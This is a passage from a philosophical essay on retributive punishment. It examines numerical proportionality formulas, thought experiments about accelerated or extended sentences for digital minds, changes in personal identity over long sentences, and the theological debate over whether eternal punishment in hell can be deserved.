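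A digital case would add further propositions, for example that the program on trial can suffer and that it is the same person who committed the crime. If each of these is also 95 per cent likely, the probability that all the propositions are true falls to 57 per cent.

Kolber's argument counts against retributive punishment as a whole and does not show how much to reduce a sentence. *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?* replies that negative retributivists can accept a good deal of uncertainty about whether a particular person deserves punishment, and that the demand for near certainty seems compelling partly because existing punishments are so harsh. That reply would do little to help someone who wanted to impose two thousand years of suffering. In *Consequentialism About Incarceration*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) accepts the main criticisms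 of standard retributivism in Kolber's later book, but argues that consequentialism has trouble with uncertainty too. Ryu and Sewell (2025), in *Punishing to Send a Message*, try to avoid the objections by justifying punishment as the expression of a fitting message.

Positive retributivists can also deny that punishing too little is a minor error, because it may wrong the victim. On Jean Hampton's theory, as Ristroph describes it, a crime expresses the message that the victim is not worth treating better, and punishment answers that message by showing that victim and offender are equals. If a light sentence leaves the message unanswered, the victim has a complaint against the court, much as Reiman thought a rape victim would if the rapist received only a small fine. In the example above, a court that considered a year too few ten times as bad as a year too many would impose the full 2,000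 years.

Hampton's theory is better at explaining why a sentence should not be trivial than why it should be as long as possible. Thirty years in prison may already show how seriously the community takes the victim, and it is unclear what another 1,970 years would add. Hampton also distinguishes retribution from revenge by saying that a retributivist who believes in equal worth does not try to lower the offender's worth. Imposing centuries of suffering could easily suggest that the community no longer considered the offender an equal.

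A court can also correct a sentence that is too short more easily than one that is too long. If it imposes 15 years and later becomes convinced that the murderer deserved 30, it could in principle add the rest, but it could never undo suffering he had already undergone. A human offender may die before the court can make such a correction, while a digital offender might still exist centuries later. So even someone who considers the two errors equally bad has a reason to start low. But if the court could resentence an offender at any time, he would never be free of the threat, so the law would need a date after which the sentence was final.

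## Numerical estimates of what equal punishment would be

A court that prefers to start low still needs a starting figure. Waldron's version of the talion cannot provide one, because it requires only that the punishment resemble the crime. Lewis (2025), in *Unlocking Lex Talionis*, tries to calculate one by treating "an eye for an eye" as a limit on how severe a punishment may be. By his estimates, which he calls conservative, respecting that limit would cut imprisonment in the United States for offences other than homicide by at least an order of magnitude, so someone who now serves five years would serve six months or less.

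The Journal of Legal Analysis published Lewis's paper in 2026 along with a reply, Bennett's *What do we need from an account of lex talionis?* (2026). The reply goes through Lewis's method and then argues against it.

### How Lewis's formula works

Lewis begins with the harm the offender risked. He measures it by estimates of what each type of crime costs, which stand in for its effect on the victim's well-being. He then multiplies the harm by three numbers between 0 and 1: the risk that the harm would occur, how much control the offender had, and how wicked his motives were. The product is the seriousness of the crime, so if any of the three numbers is zero, the seriousness is too. For example, a man who smashes a window while sleepwalking has no control, so he deserves no punishment, however much the window cost.

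The formula counts the harm risked, whether or not it happens. If two people shoot at a stranger with the same chance of killing him, and only one hits, their crimes are equally serious under the formula. Deuteronomy's rule about the malicious witness works similarly.

On the other side of the equation is the punishment's cost to the offender's well-being. Lewis takes well-being to be either a matter of pleasure and pain or a matter of getting what one wants, because he thinks only theories of these two kinds allow a court to compare one person's loss with another's. The proportionate punishment is the one that makes the two sides equal:

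harm × risk × control × wickedness = the offender's loss of well-being

None of the three multipliers can exceed 1, so the punishment can never cost the offender more than the harm he risked.

Lewis answers the anchoring problem directly by comparing the harm of being killed with the harm of being imprisoned. He calculates that 40 years in an American prison is not too lenient a punishment for murder and is, if anything, too severe. He then holds that figure fixed and places lesser crimes, from rape down to theft, on the same scale.

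Most prisoners serving life sentences would not choose to die instead, which suggests that death is worse for them than a lifetime in prison. If so, 40 years might be too little for a young murderer. Lewis replies that people's choices are not always a good guide to their well-being. That is true, but he then needs other evidence about how bad prison is compared with death.

### One robbery in numbers

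This example returns to the man who robs a shop at knifepoint, using invented inputs rather than Lewis's own. If one unit is the well-being that a person loses in a month of prison, a murder for which all three multipliers are 1 is worth 480 units, or 40 years. The robbery does 20 units of harm, a twenty-fourth as much as the murder, and the robber was certain to cause it, so the risk is 1. He was drunk, which puts his control at 0.8, and he wanted the money to pay a debt, which puts his wickedness at 0.5.

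20 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8 units, or eight months in prison

If the right anchor for murder were 60 years, his term would rise to a year. A sober robber with the worst possible motives would get 20 months under the original anchor. The robbery would have to be at least an eighth as harmful as a murder to justify the five years everyone agreed on earlier.

Another difficulty is deciding which of the robber's losses count. *Against Proportional Punishment* observes that most people think offenders should get credit for time in jail before trial, although pretrial detention is technically not punishment. It argues that if hardship the state inflicts before a conviction counts, hardship the state inflicts afterwards should count too. On Lewis's formula, a robber who waited three months in jail would have five months left to serve. Restrictions the state placed on him after his release could count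 toward some of those months.

### Bennett's reply

Bennett shares Lewis's dismay at American sentencing, but he thinks Lewis chose the parts of his formula because courts could use them, not because they were independently plausible. For example, Lewis assumes that a proportionate punishment must equal the crime. Proportion does not usually mean equality. If someone does you a favour, your thanks should be neither grudging nor excessive, but they need not be worth as much as the favour. Bennett says most people interested in retributivism would reject such a literal reading of the idea that punishment should fit the crime.

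He also objects to measuring seriousness by harm. Suppose two men commit identical rapes, one in a society that cares well for victims and the other in one that neglects and stigmatises them. The second victim will probably suffer more, so the second man would receive a harsher punishment under Lewis's formula, although other people caused the difference. The formula is also hard to apply to wrongs that harm nobody and to dangers nobody can estimate. Bennett could avoid these problems by starting from how seriously the offender wronged the victim. But equal punishment would then make little sense, since nobody thinks the court should wrong the offender in return.

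Control and wickedness come in degrees, but Bennett doubts that anyone can put them on a numerical scale. In the robbery example, a judge who set control at 0.6 and wickedness at 0.3 would impose less than four months, while one who set them at 1 and 0.8 would impose 16 months. This problem is serious if the formula is meant to set the sentence, but less so if it is meant to set a ceiling, because a court that cannot measure the two multipliers can set both to 1 to get a maximum of 20 months.

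Bennett's most important objection is that Lewis does not explain why anyone should want punishment to follow the talion. If someone dismissed Lewis's shorter sentences as "soft liberal claptrap", he could not give the normal reply, which is to show that the result follows from values the critic has reason to accept. Other formulas could give equally definite answers, and Lewis has not shown why his is the right one. Bennett thinks the paper relies on readers finding the lenient results attractive, though he notes that Lewis denied implying this.

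Like Waldron, Lewis takes no position on what justifies punishment. Bennett doubts that this neutrality is possible. If Antony Duff is right that offenders deserve a penance, it is hard to see why they would deserve a loss equal to the harm they caused. Bennett finds it difficult to describe any version of retributivism that fits all of Lewis's assumptions.

Some retributivists, however, may have the reason that Bennett finds missing. They believe that a wrongdoer should suffer as much as his victims did, so they already accept equality and measure crimes by suffering. A community of such people could not easily dismiss Lewis's result for robbery. By the same reasoning, it would have to accept whatever the formula implied about someone who had tormented 10,000 minds.

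Bennett would start instead from apology and condemnation, which people often and skilfully judge to be excessive or inadequate. He compares punishment to other acts that mark an important event, such as carrying a relative's coffin to the grave. He thinks the right way to mark a serious wrong is to dissociate from the wrongdoer, as in his argument about multiple offences. He finds it highly implausible that such judgements would support mass incarceration, but he offers no figures. Apologising to friends and colleagues also gives people little practice in judging enormous crimes.

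### Asking people how much prison they would accept

In *From Damage Caps to Decarceration*, Bambauer and Roth (2021) estimate the harm of a crime by asking people how long they would be willing to spend in prison to avoid it. They base their limit on punishment on *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a civil case in which the Supreme Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages against an insurance company when the compensation was $1 million. The Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Bambauer and Roth propose the same presumptive limit for prison sentences. If nobody would spend more than two months in prison to avoid being robbed of a wallet, a court should presumptively not imprison the robber for more than twenty months.

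They tested the idea in a small survey. Each participant first read or watched one of three accounts of life in prison, including a three-minute video that a prisoner in Florida had secretly filmed. Each then read about one of four crimes (two assaults and two burglaries) and gave the longest time they would spend in prison to prevent it. In the simple assault, the attacker punches the victim in the eye and leaves a bruise. In the aggravated assault, he uses a baseball bat, and the victim is temporarily blinded and needs reconstructive surgery. In both burglaries, the thief takes an $800 camera.

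| Crime | Median answer | 75th percentile | Answers under one day | Minnesota's lowest guideline sentence | That sentence divided by the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple assault | 10 minutes | 5 days | 61% | 12 months | 73 |
| Aggravated assault | 1 month | 6 months | 23% | 74 months | 12 |
| Burglary, resident at work | None | 2 days | 67% | 18 months | 273 |
| Burglary, resident in the backyard | 1 hour | 3 days | 59% | 21 months | 210 |

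Three-quarters of respondents gave the figure in the third column or a lower one. To favour the state, Bambauer and Roth compared that figure with the most lenient sentence in the guidelines. Even so, only the aggravated assault came close to the limit, at 12 to 1 in Minnesota and 10 to 1 in New York.

Bambauer and Roth call the survey a proof of concept. They collected 1,200 responses but had to discard nearly half for inconsistent answers, leaving 641. Strongly conservative respondents did not differ significantly from moderates, while strong liberals would accept slightly less prison time to avoid a burglary. Earlier surveys had also produced widely varying answers. In a 2015 study by Nicolas Scurich, people who thought false convictions were worse than false acquittals would typically rather suffer five violent assaults than spend one day in prison. People who thought the opposite would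 typically accept thirty days in prison to avoid one assault. The second group would therefore accept at least 150 times as much prison time as the first to avoid an assault.

The ratios in the table also probably exaggerate how excessive the sentences are. Bambauer and Roth say that even one day in jail is highly disruptive. Much of the harm of prison may therefore come at the start, when a person might lose a job or leave children without care, and eighteen months would then be less than 273 times as bad as two days. The survey also counts only harm to the immediate victim. The median response equated the burglary of an empty house with no time in prison, and multiplying that by ten still gives no time in prison. Few retributivists would accept that burglars of empty houses may never be imprisoned.

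Lewis and the survey use different evidence, but both suggest that American sentences for many ordinary crimes are much longer than equal return would permit. Lewis treats equality as the maximum, whereas Bambauer and Roth would allow up to ten times as much, to leave room for retribution and deterrence beyond the harm. If 40 years in prison is as bad as being murdered, their ratio would permit 400 years. They remark that nobody can serve more than 140 years in prison for any crime, but a digital murderer could serve all 400.

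### Digital victims and offenders

Neither method was designed for digital minds, and several of the inputs would change. Wee, Sznycer and Krems (2025) argue in *Laws about bodily damage originate from shared intuitions* that laws about injury, from the talion to modern workers' compensation, grew out of common intuitions about the value of body parts. Those intuitions would help little in valuing an eye that an operator could restore in a second, or in assessing a torment that no human has undergone. Survey respondents could only guess how much prison time they would accept to avoid such a torment.

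The harm of death might increase enormously. Suppose a murder victim would have had 40 more good years, and that a year in prison is worth nothing to the murderer, who therefore loses one good year for each year served. Forty years in prison then equals the victim's loss. (This is a simplification, not Lewis's calculation.) If the victim were a digital mind that would have lived happily for another 10,000 years, equal return would permit 10,000 years in prison. If someone had saved a copy of the victim that morning and could restore it, the loss might be less than a day. But Lewis counts the harm risked, so the murderer would deserve more if the copy might have failed.

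Counting risk could also justify very long sentences for crimes that hurt nobody. Suppose someone deliberately runs a program that has a 1 per cent chance of tormenting 10,000 minds for two years each, and none of them is harmed. If a court adds the possible losses together, the harm at stake is 20,000 years of torment, and multiplying by the 1 per cent risk gives 200 years. If the offender had full control and a wickedness of 0.5, they deserve a loss as bad as 100 years of torment.

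On the offender's side, the formula has an advantage over a maximum in calendar years. If a court measures well-being by what the prisoner experiences, it cannot exceed the limit by running him faster. At a thousand times human speed, he would reach the 40-year limit in about fifteen days, and the court would have to stop. If each experienced year were made five times as bad, the limit would fall to eight experienced years. The result is different if well-being consists in getting what one wants. A father who wants to watch his daughter grow up would then lose far more in 40 calendar years than in fifteen days, even if both sentences felt the same to him.

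If a prisoner got used to prison, his sentence would have to be even longer to equal the harm he did. Suppose he loses 100 units of well-being in the first century, and half as much in each later century as in the one before. He would lose less than 200 units in total however long he served, so no sentence could equal a harm of 300. A court committed to equality would have to make the prison harsher or accept that he could never lose enough. Bennett asks whether Lewis measures severity by the actual offender's loss or by a typical offender's. Digital minds might differ so much in speed and sensitivity that a court would have no typical offender to use.

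These estimates cannot show that equal return is just, but a retributivist who wants a very long sentence has to explain why hers is so far above them. A sentence of 2,000 years for a single murder is fifty times Lewis's anchor and five times what the 10-to-1 ratio would allow. She cannot justify the difference by the murderer's wickedness, because the multiplier for wickedness cannot exceed 1. If she raises it above 1, she is saying that he deserves to lose more than he took, and she has given up the talion. Otherwise she has to argue that the victim lost far more than Lewis thinks, which is hard to believe about a human victim but might be true of a digital one.

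## Thought experiments about lengthened and accelerated sentences

*Enhanced punishment*, a 2013 post by the philosopher Rebecca Roache on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, describes four ways a retributivist might carry out sentences of a thousand years. Roache was responding to the murder of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whose mother and stepfather had starved him, beaten him and held him under water. A court had just sentenced each of them to life with a minimum of thirty years, in prisons that had to feed them, keep their cells clean and hear their complaints. Roache called this "almost laughably inadequate" and asked whether technology could make such punishments more severe without making them inhumane.

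One way to make punishment harsher was to give murderers treatments that stop ageing, so that a life sentence could last several hundred years. Another was to upload a murderer's mind to a computer and run it a million times faster than a brain. A prison might also make time seem to pass more slowly, as it does for people who are frightened or whose bodies are cold. Finally, robots could replace prison officers. Human officers' safety depends on keeping prisoners fairly content, and Roache thought this limited how unpleasant a prison could be.

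Many readers took all this as a proposal. In March 2014, in *The future of punishment*, Roache replied that she endorsed none of the methods and was considering them as an exercise in philosophy. She was raising a problem for retributivists. If punishment must be both proportional and humane, people who have treated a child inhumanely can never get all they deserve. New methods might narrow the gap by being harsher than a British prison but milder than torture. A month later, in *More cyborg justice*, she said she had first thought that pure retributivists would have to endorse such methods, but had since realised the matter was less simple. It was unclear how the methods would affect severity, and she suspected that much of what people mean by "humane" is only "familiar".

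The New Atlantis, an American journal, did not accept that Roache was only considering the idea, since she had given detailed reasons for the punishments and only cursory ones against them. The complaint is fair of her first post, which she admitted was more emotional than her usual writing. But a retributivist still has to answer the question, whatever her motives for asking it.

These thought experiments are good for testing whether someone's principles are consistent, because they separate things that always go together in a real prison, such as experienced time and clock time. They are much less useful for judging how bad a thousand years in prison would be, because nobody has lived that long. A reader who feels that a thousand years is right for Daniel's killers might feel the same about ten thousand.

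### Experienced time and clock time

Roache took her figures for the uploaded mind from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that a mind running a million times faster than ours could do a thousand years of thinking in eight and a half hours. The figure is closer to 8.8 hours, which is a thousandth of a year. The table gives the clock time for several sentences.

| Sentence as the prisoner experiences it | Clock time at 1,000 times human speed | Clock time at 1,000,000 times human speed |
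|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.8 days | 2.6 minutes |
| 40 years | 15 days | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 years | 1 year | 8.8 hours |
| 20,000 years | 20 years | 7.3 days |

Lewis uses forty years as the anchor sentence for murder. At the higher speed, an operator who ended the sentence an hour late would add 114 subjective years to it.

Roache imagined an uploaded criminal who would experience a thousand years of hard labour, then centuries of rehabilitation in a few more hours, and return to the world by sunset. She seriously doubted that anyone would ever settle whether uploading moves a person into a computer, kills him or copies him. This matters to a retributivist because if the upload is only a copy, the criminal himself may have gone unpunished.

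Suppose uploading works and an uploaded murderer runs at a million times human speed. A maximum sentence of forty years would free him after about 21 minutes of calendar time if it meant experienced years, but only after 40 million experienced years if it meant calendar years.

A retributivist who likes the idea of a thousand-year sentence in a single day has already chosen between these readings, because the murderer serves a thousand years only if experienced years count. She can't then switch to calendar time when someone asks whether he served more than the maximum. In calendar time he served less than nine hours, which is absurdly little for a murder.

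Counting only calendar time also has odd results in the other direction. If an operator paused the murderer's program for forty years and then restarted it, the murderer would have served his full sentence by the calendar but would notice only that the date had changed. Few people who believe in deserved suffering would count that as punishment.

Calendar time might still matter for other reasons. If a murderer went free 21 minutes after his sentence began, his victim's family would be hard to persuade that the court had taken the crime seriously. A code could address both concerns by setting the maximum sentence in experienced years and the minimum in calendar years. With a maximum of forty experienced years and a minimum of ten calendar years, for example, nobody could run the prisoner at more than four times human speed on average.

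### Whether severity depends on experience

Legal scholars debated a related question before Roache wrote. In *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, Kolber (2009) imagines two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and spend four years in identical prisons. Sensitive lives in constant fear and distress, while Insensitive finds prison merely difficult and unpleasant. Kolber argues that Sensitive's punishment is harsher, and that most retributivists are committed to taking this into account. He doesn't conclude that Sensitive should serve a shorter term, since there may be good practical reasons to give both offenders the same sentence.

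In another of Kolber's examples, which is closer to digital punishment, a sadistic warden adds a substance to the prison's water that greatly increases the prisoners' fear and anxiety, without changing their cells or the length of their terms. Kolber argues that if we could ignore how prisoners feel, we would have no moral grounds to object. He also describes a man under house arrest who happens to stay at home all week and never learns that a guard was outside, and a prisoner who falls into a coma. He thinks neither has undergone retributive punishment, because neither was aware of his confinement.

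Gray (2010), in *Punishment as Suffering*, defines punishment in objective terms and treats the offender's suffering as one of its contingent effects. Equal sentences may cause unequal suffering, but they are unequal punishments only if punishment is suffering, which Gray thinks retributivists should deny. He also thinks Kolber's view leads to absurd results, such as lighter sentences for rich and sensitive offenders than for people toughened by poverty. Dan Markel and Chad Flanders took the same side as Gray, and Simons (2009), in *Retributivists Need Not and Should Not Endorse the Subjectivist Account of Punishment*, had already replied directly to Kolber.

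Gray's distinction between punishment and suffering could allow an accelerated sentence to stay within a desert ceiling. He writes that an offender can, without contradiction, receive a proportionate punishment and a disproportionate amount of suffering. If a computer runs a robber's mind so fast that he lives through five thousand years during a five-year sentence, his punishment is still five years of confinement, as the law allows. The other 4,995 years are an effect of the punishment, and on a strict reading the ceiling doesn't cover them. Nobody has to intend him any harm, since the higher speed might be the computer's default setting.

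Gray was not writing about such cases, and he has ways to avoid this result. He agrees that suffering matters, so he could condemn the extra years as cruelty even if they are not part of the punishment. The robber's protection would then depend on a rule against cruelty rather than on what he deserves. A better answer is that speed is an objective feature of a sentence. A technician can read it from the machine without asking the prisoner how he feels, and it can be the same for Sensitive and Insensitive. Someone who shares Gray's view could therefore count experienced years, much as she would consider the size of a cell, and still refuse to adjust sentences to each prisoner's temperament.

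Kolber would presumably say that speed matters because of what the prisoner goes through, and it is hard to see another reason. But we can concede this without measuring each prisoner's distress. *Retribution and the Experience of Punishment* (Buccafusco 2010), written with John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur in reply to Gray, Markel and Flanders, argues that theorists should take account of how offenders typically experience punishment. A typical prisoner at a thousand times human speed experiences a thousand times as many years, so a court could recognise the difference without knowing anything about him in particular.

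Retributivists who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer can't use Gray's distinction. If a murderer deserves to suffer, a ceiling on what he deserves must be a ceiling on suffering. So the people most attracted to amplified punishment will find it hardest to deny that experienced years count toward the ceiling. Gray acknowledges that some retributivists think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, but says he is defending a different view.

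Someone who treats desert only as a ceiling has less need to measure each prisoner's distress. In Kolber's example, the maximum sentence for murder is forty years. Sensitive might experience twenty years in prison as Insensitive experiences thirty, and his punishment would still be below the limit. Kolber adds that courts have to consider experience when they set the limit itself. A sentence well below the maximum can leave room for ordinary differences in temperament, but not for a thousandfold difference in mental speed, which would make twenty years feel like 20,000.

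### Old cruelties and new ones

In a comment on Roache's first post, David Wallace pointed out that nobody needs advanced technology to make punishment worse, since whips, racks and starvation diets have existed for centuries. He argued that Britain does not use them because it considers it wrong for the state to inflict so much suffering on anyone, even people who have inflicted as much themselves. He concluded that Britain had already rejected the idea that a punishment must match the suffering of the crime. Anyone who still believes in matching can use the old methods, so the new ones are irrelevant.

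A retributivist has to accept Wallace's conclusion only if she rejects the old cruelties, so a community that still flogs murderers and sees nothing wrong with it does not have to accept it. Many retributivists do reject such cruelties. Kant would not let the state torture a murderer who had tortured his victim, and Reiman thought that torture could be deserved and still be wrong. They would have to ask whether a thousand years of confinement is wrong for the same reasons. Roache replied to Wallace that some punishments might be harsher than today's without being inhumane, and that she would not support any that turned out to be inhumane.

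Wallace's claim that technology is irrelevant is less convincing. Racks and starvation eventually kill people, so no state has ever been able to make someone suffer for a thousand years. A community could have used every old method without ever having to decide whether such a punishment was excessive.

In *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* (Practical Ethics), Luke Davies argued that several of the new methods are themselves torture. If a drug speeds up a prisoner's thoughts but the world around him stays at its usual pace, he is effectively alone with his thoughts. If he thought a million times faster than normal, an officer's one-second delay in answering a question would feel like more than eleven days. A simulated prison could run at the prisoner's own speed, but Davies thought that a thousand years of hard labour there would still do severe psychological damage. He didn't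 think a retributivist should find this acceptable either, since thirty years without liberty is already a severe punishment.

Davies admitted that he had no principle for distinguishing torture from punishment that is severe but fair. Anders Sandberg, who was writing a paper on the subject with Roache and Hannah Maslen, asked whether calling a punishment "grossly inhumane" was more than a judgement based on current cultural standards. A retributivist can therefore dispute the label. But if she wants the offender to understand his punishment as condemnation, the damage to his mind is harder to dismiss, because someone wrecked by centuries of isolation might not understand anything.

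Technology might also make punishment shorter. Roache imagined a drug that made offenders feel intense empathy for the victim and remorse for the crime. The experience would be unpleasant enough for retributivists to accept it in place of a long prison term. She thought this might be more humane than prison, and she found it horrifying that people can go to prison very young and die there. A retributivist who says that 8.8 hours can contain a thousand years of punishment has little reason to reject the drug just because it works quickly.

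### How bad a very long sentence would be

A longer sentence is not always worse. Roache notes that many American death row prisoners try to get their sentences commuted to life in prison, so they apparently prefer the longer punishment. Owen Schaefer, in another comment on her first post, worried that extending a murderer's life might accidentally benefit him.

Whether extending a murderer's life to lengthen his sentence would benefit him depends on what he would have had otherwise. If everyone lives for a thousand years, a murderer imprisoned for three hundred loses three hundred years of freedom. If other people die at eighty and the state keeps only murderers alive, most of his sentence is life he would not otherwise have had. Those extra years harm him only if life in prison is worse than no life at all. Practical Ethics' *Lifespan Enhancement and Punishment* discusses the opposite policy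 of refusing prisoners life-extending treatment. If long lives became normal, this might resemble withholding medical care, although a criminal might have forfeited his right to the treatment.

Sandberg doubted that courts could match a sentence to a crime with any precision. He wrote that whether prison is hell or heaven depends on the prisoner's state of mind, and that later events can change how bad it is. He also pointed out that someone with a thousand-year sentence who dies after thirty years never serves the other 970. If the law allows an error that large, it might also allow equally large changes to sentences when circumstances change.

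A retributivist needn't agree that the law accepts the error, because courts can't stop prisoners from dying, a reply Sandberg mentions. It is harder for her to deny that courts are imprecise. If she measures severity by experience, she has to admit that they are guessing, and the error from a wrong guess grows with the length of the sentence. Suppose a year in prison is 20 per cent worse than the court assumed. A five-year sentence is then too harsh by the equivalent of one year, and a thousand-year sentence by the equivalent of two hundred. Gray could avoid the problem by leaving distress out of the measurement, but then he would also have to leave it out when arguing that a long sentence was harsh enough.

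It isn't clear whether a guess about how much prisoners would suffer under such long sentences would be too high or too low. Davies expected them to attempt suicide far more often than prisoners do now. Sandberg thought that most people would adapt, because they are good at finding hope in small things. Davies agreed that only evidence could settle this and said he would change his mind if it proved him wrong. If Sandberg is right, a retributivist who wants prisoners to suffer may get very little suffering from the later centuries of a sentence.

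Longer lives could also make existing sentences harsher. A term like Atdom Patsalis's 292 years for burglary is in practice a life sentence. If medicine could keep a burglar alive for three centuries, he would serve the full term, which his judge never expected. Sandberg said retributivists would then have to update existing sentences to keep them proportional. Anyone who believes in a punishment ceiling should agree, unless they think burglars deserve three centuries in prison.

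### Punishing someone who has changed

Some people commit a murder as teenagers and are still in prison thirty to sixty years later. Lichtenberg (2019), in *Against Life Without Parole*, asks what point there is in punishing someone who knows he did wrong, no longer identifies with what he did and bears little resemblance to the person who did it. She thinks he is the same person in one sense and a different one in another. She quotes the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who argues that mental states are relevant to punishment, so two stages of one person with radically different attitudes to his crime can deserve different punishments.

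If sixty years can change someone that much, a thousand presumably could too. A retributivist can reply that desert depends on what the offender did, which later remorse cannot alter. Kant would hardly have exempted the last murderer in his island example from execution for being sorry. The mental states that usually determine guilt are also those an offender had during the crime, so Lackey needs a further reason to count later ones. Retributivists who see punishment as a penance have such a reason, because a prisoner who has fully repented has already achieved the purpose of his punishment.

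But the reply assumes that the prisoner is still the person who committed the crime. Suppose that after 800 years he has no memory of the murder and shares no beliefs, attachments or habits with the murderer. If responsibility requires some psychological continuity, the prison is now holding an innocent person, which even positive retributivists forbid. If it requires only that the same program has been running all along, he is still guilty. A retributivist can hold either view, so she need not accept that very long sentences end up punishing the innocent. If she is unsure which view is right, though, she has a reason to release him long before year 800.

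An operator might try to prevent the change by restoring the murderer every year from a copy saved on the day of his conviction. In year 999 he would still closely resemble the man who committed the crime, but he would never remember more than one year of punishment. A retributivist who only adds up suffering could count this as nearly a thousand years, but one who wants the murderer to understand what he has lost through his crime could not, because the murderer would always think his sentence had only recently begun.

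Lichtenberg accepts that people who commit the worst crimes deserve punishment, but argues that the state must consider releasing them once they have served a reasonable term, repented and stopped being dangerous. Defenders of whole-life sentences answer that some murderers deserve to stay in prison however much they change. Lichtenberg finds this answer slightly paradoxical. If someone like Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, will not change, her rule also allows the state to keep him in prison. If he cannot change, it is doubtful that he was ever responsible. The second point is weaker, since a man might act freely and only later become incapable of change.

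Some European courts also require that prisoners have a chance of release. In 1977 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that life imprisonment is humane only if the prisoner has a realistic chance of regaining his freedom. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights held that a life sentence must be open to review, so that the authorities can consider whether the prisoner has changed so much that his detention is no longer justified. The German court based its ruling on human dignity and the European court on the ban on inhuman or degrading punishment, so a retributivist community might not feel bound by either. If it did hold reviews, it would have to adapt them to accelerated sentences. At a million times human speed, a review every 25 experienced years would be due every 13 minutes, and a one-day hearing would last more than 2,700 years for the prisoner unless someone paused him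 first.

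## The dispute over eternal punishment

The traditional Christian hell is permanent, unlike a life sentence in Europe, which must be open to review. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell*, Jonathan Kvanvig defines the traditional doctrine by four claims: hell exists to punish people whose lives on earth warrant it, nobody can escape, some people will go there, and they will be conscious there forever. Believers have argued for centuries about whether anyone could deserve this. Most people on both sides accept that wrongdoers deserve punishment, which makes this the longest dispute among retributivists about unlimited suffering.

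Some Christians avoid the argument by denying that hell is mainly a punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought*, ordinary Christians commonly see heaven and hell as just deserved compensation for how people lived, but most theologians find this view too simple. Kvanvig describes an alternative in which hell exists to honour the choice of people who reject God, though he remarks that few churchgoers think of it that way.

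### The proportionality problem

The objection to eternal punishment is a short argument.

1. Human beings can do only a finite amount of wrong.
2. A finite amount of wrong deserves only a finite amount of punishment.
3. Eternal torment is an infinite amount of punishment.
4. Therefore no human being deserves eternal torment.

Effingham (2024) remarks in *Would God Really Send Me to Hell for Stealing a Wispa Bar?* that even Vlad the Impaler must have served his time after twenty-six million years.

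This argument avoids the anchoring problem because it doesn't require anyone to know how much punishment a crime deserves. A court that can't tell whether a murderer deserves 30 years or 2,000 can still see that an endless sentence would exceed both. But the argument doesn't rule out any finite sentence, even one of 26 million or a billion years.

Some critics of hell make the stronger claim that a punishment should not last much longer than the wrongdoing. Holdier, in *Hell and Universalism*, reports the argument that people can sin for little more than a century, so even thousands of years in hell would be unfair. That seems mistaken, because a murder can take a second and nobody thinks the sentence should be as short. The first premise is about how grave a wrong is, regardless of how long it took. Augustine already defended punishments that outlast their offences.

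The third premise is open to doubt. Suffering that keeps shrinking can go on forever and still add up to a finite amount. If people got used to hell, as the prisoner got used to prison, their endless punishment could therefore stay below a finite ceiling. But Adams (1975), in *Hell and the God of Justice*, describes the predominant Christian conception of hell as everlasting torment and total unhappiness, with no hope of escape. The operator of a digital hell might likewise prevent a prisoner from ever getting used to it.

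One kind of offender might be an exception to the first premise. Suppose someone starts a program designed to torment a mind forever. If it never stopped, the harm would be infinite, and equal return would permit endless punishment. More probably, someone would switch it off, and if that happened after 300 years, the offender would have inflicted 300 years of torment. On Lewis's formula, however, courts count the harm risked, and any chance of infinite harm gives an infinite result. A one-in-a-billion risk would then be as serious as a certainty, which no retributivist who cares about ranking crimes could accept.

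### Offending someone infinitely great

The best-known defence of eternal punishment denies that human wrongs are finite. Anselm, an eleventh-century archbishop, argued that people owe God total honour, so any sin puts them in infinite debt to him. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American preacher, based a similar argument on God's infinite loveliness, as *Heaven and Hell, Doctrines of* explains. Thomas Aquinas argued that injuring a prince is worse than injuring a commoner, and that God is infinitely greater than any prince.

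Effingham reduces the defence to two claims. Every wrong injures God, whoever else it injures, and any wrong that injures God deserves infinite punishment. It follows that someone who steals a chocolate bar deserves eternity in hell.

Anselm supported the first claim by saying that every sin disobeys God. But many people have never heard of God's commands, and others have good reason to think the commands are fictional. Like Adams and Kvanvig before him, Effingham doesn't think such people deserve hell for disobedience. He finds two other arguments more promising. One is that a perfectly good being who sees everything would be outraged by every wrong. The other is that a being who loves everyone would be saddened by it. Courts already take account of what a murder does to the victim's family. The wrongdoer need not know he is causing the extra harm. A man who urinates on a church wall is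 to blame for offending a busload of nuns, even if he thought nobody was watching.

Kvanvig also considers an argument from dependence. Harming an infant also wrongs its parents, but harming a middle-aged adult usually doesn't, because the adult no longer depends on them. If God keeps everything in existence from moment to moment, no creature ever becomes independent of God.

Adams attacked the claim that God's greatness makes sins against him infinitely grave. In her example, which Futility Closet's *Face Value* (2022) reproduces, an ordinary person named Green slaps the doctor and humanitarian Albert Schweitzer, and Schweitzer slaps another ordinary person, White. Schweitzer is if anything more to blame than Green, because we expect more of a man with long habits of self-control. Guilt seems to depend more on the character of the person who gives the slap than on the character of the person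 who receives it. If so, human weakness should reduce our guilt, and God's perfection need not increase it. Adams was arguing against the idea, as quoted in Analytic Scholasticism (2013), that "certain principles of justice" require everlasting torment for people who are sinful enough.

Effingham thinks the victim's character matters too. Stealing £100,000 from a hard-working doctor who volunteers at weekends seems to deserve more punishment than stealing it from a crooked politician. Adams could accept this, since both people's characters might count. But Effingham denies that counting the victim's character leads to infinite punishment. Suppose someone writes you cheques for £250, £125, £62.50, and so on forever. You receive infinitely many cheques but only £500 in total. Deserved punishment might similarly rise with the victim's goodness without ever passing a cap. If the man outside the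 church deserves a £25 fine, the nuns might raise it to £35, but a group of saints in their place wouldn't raise it to the loss of a hand.

A perfect being's goodness may also not be infinite in the relevant sense. *Do We Deserve Infinite Suffering?*, an essay replying to Ethan Muse's recent defence of hell, suggests that someone who always does right might have only twice the dignity of someone who does right half the time.

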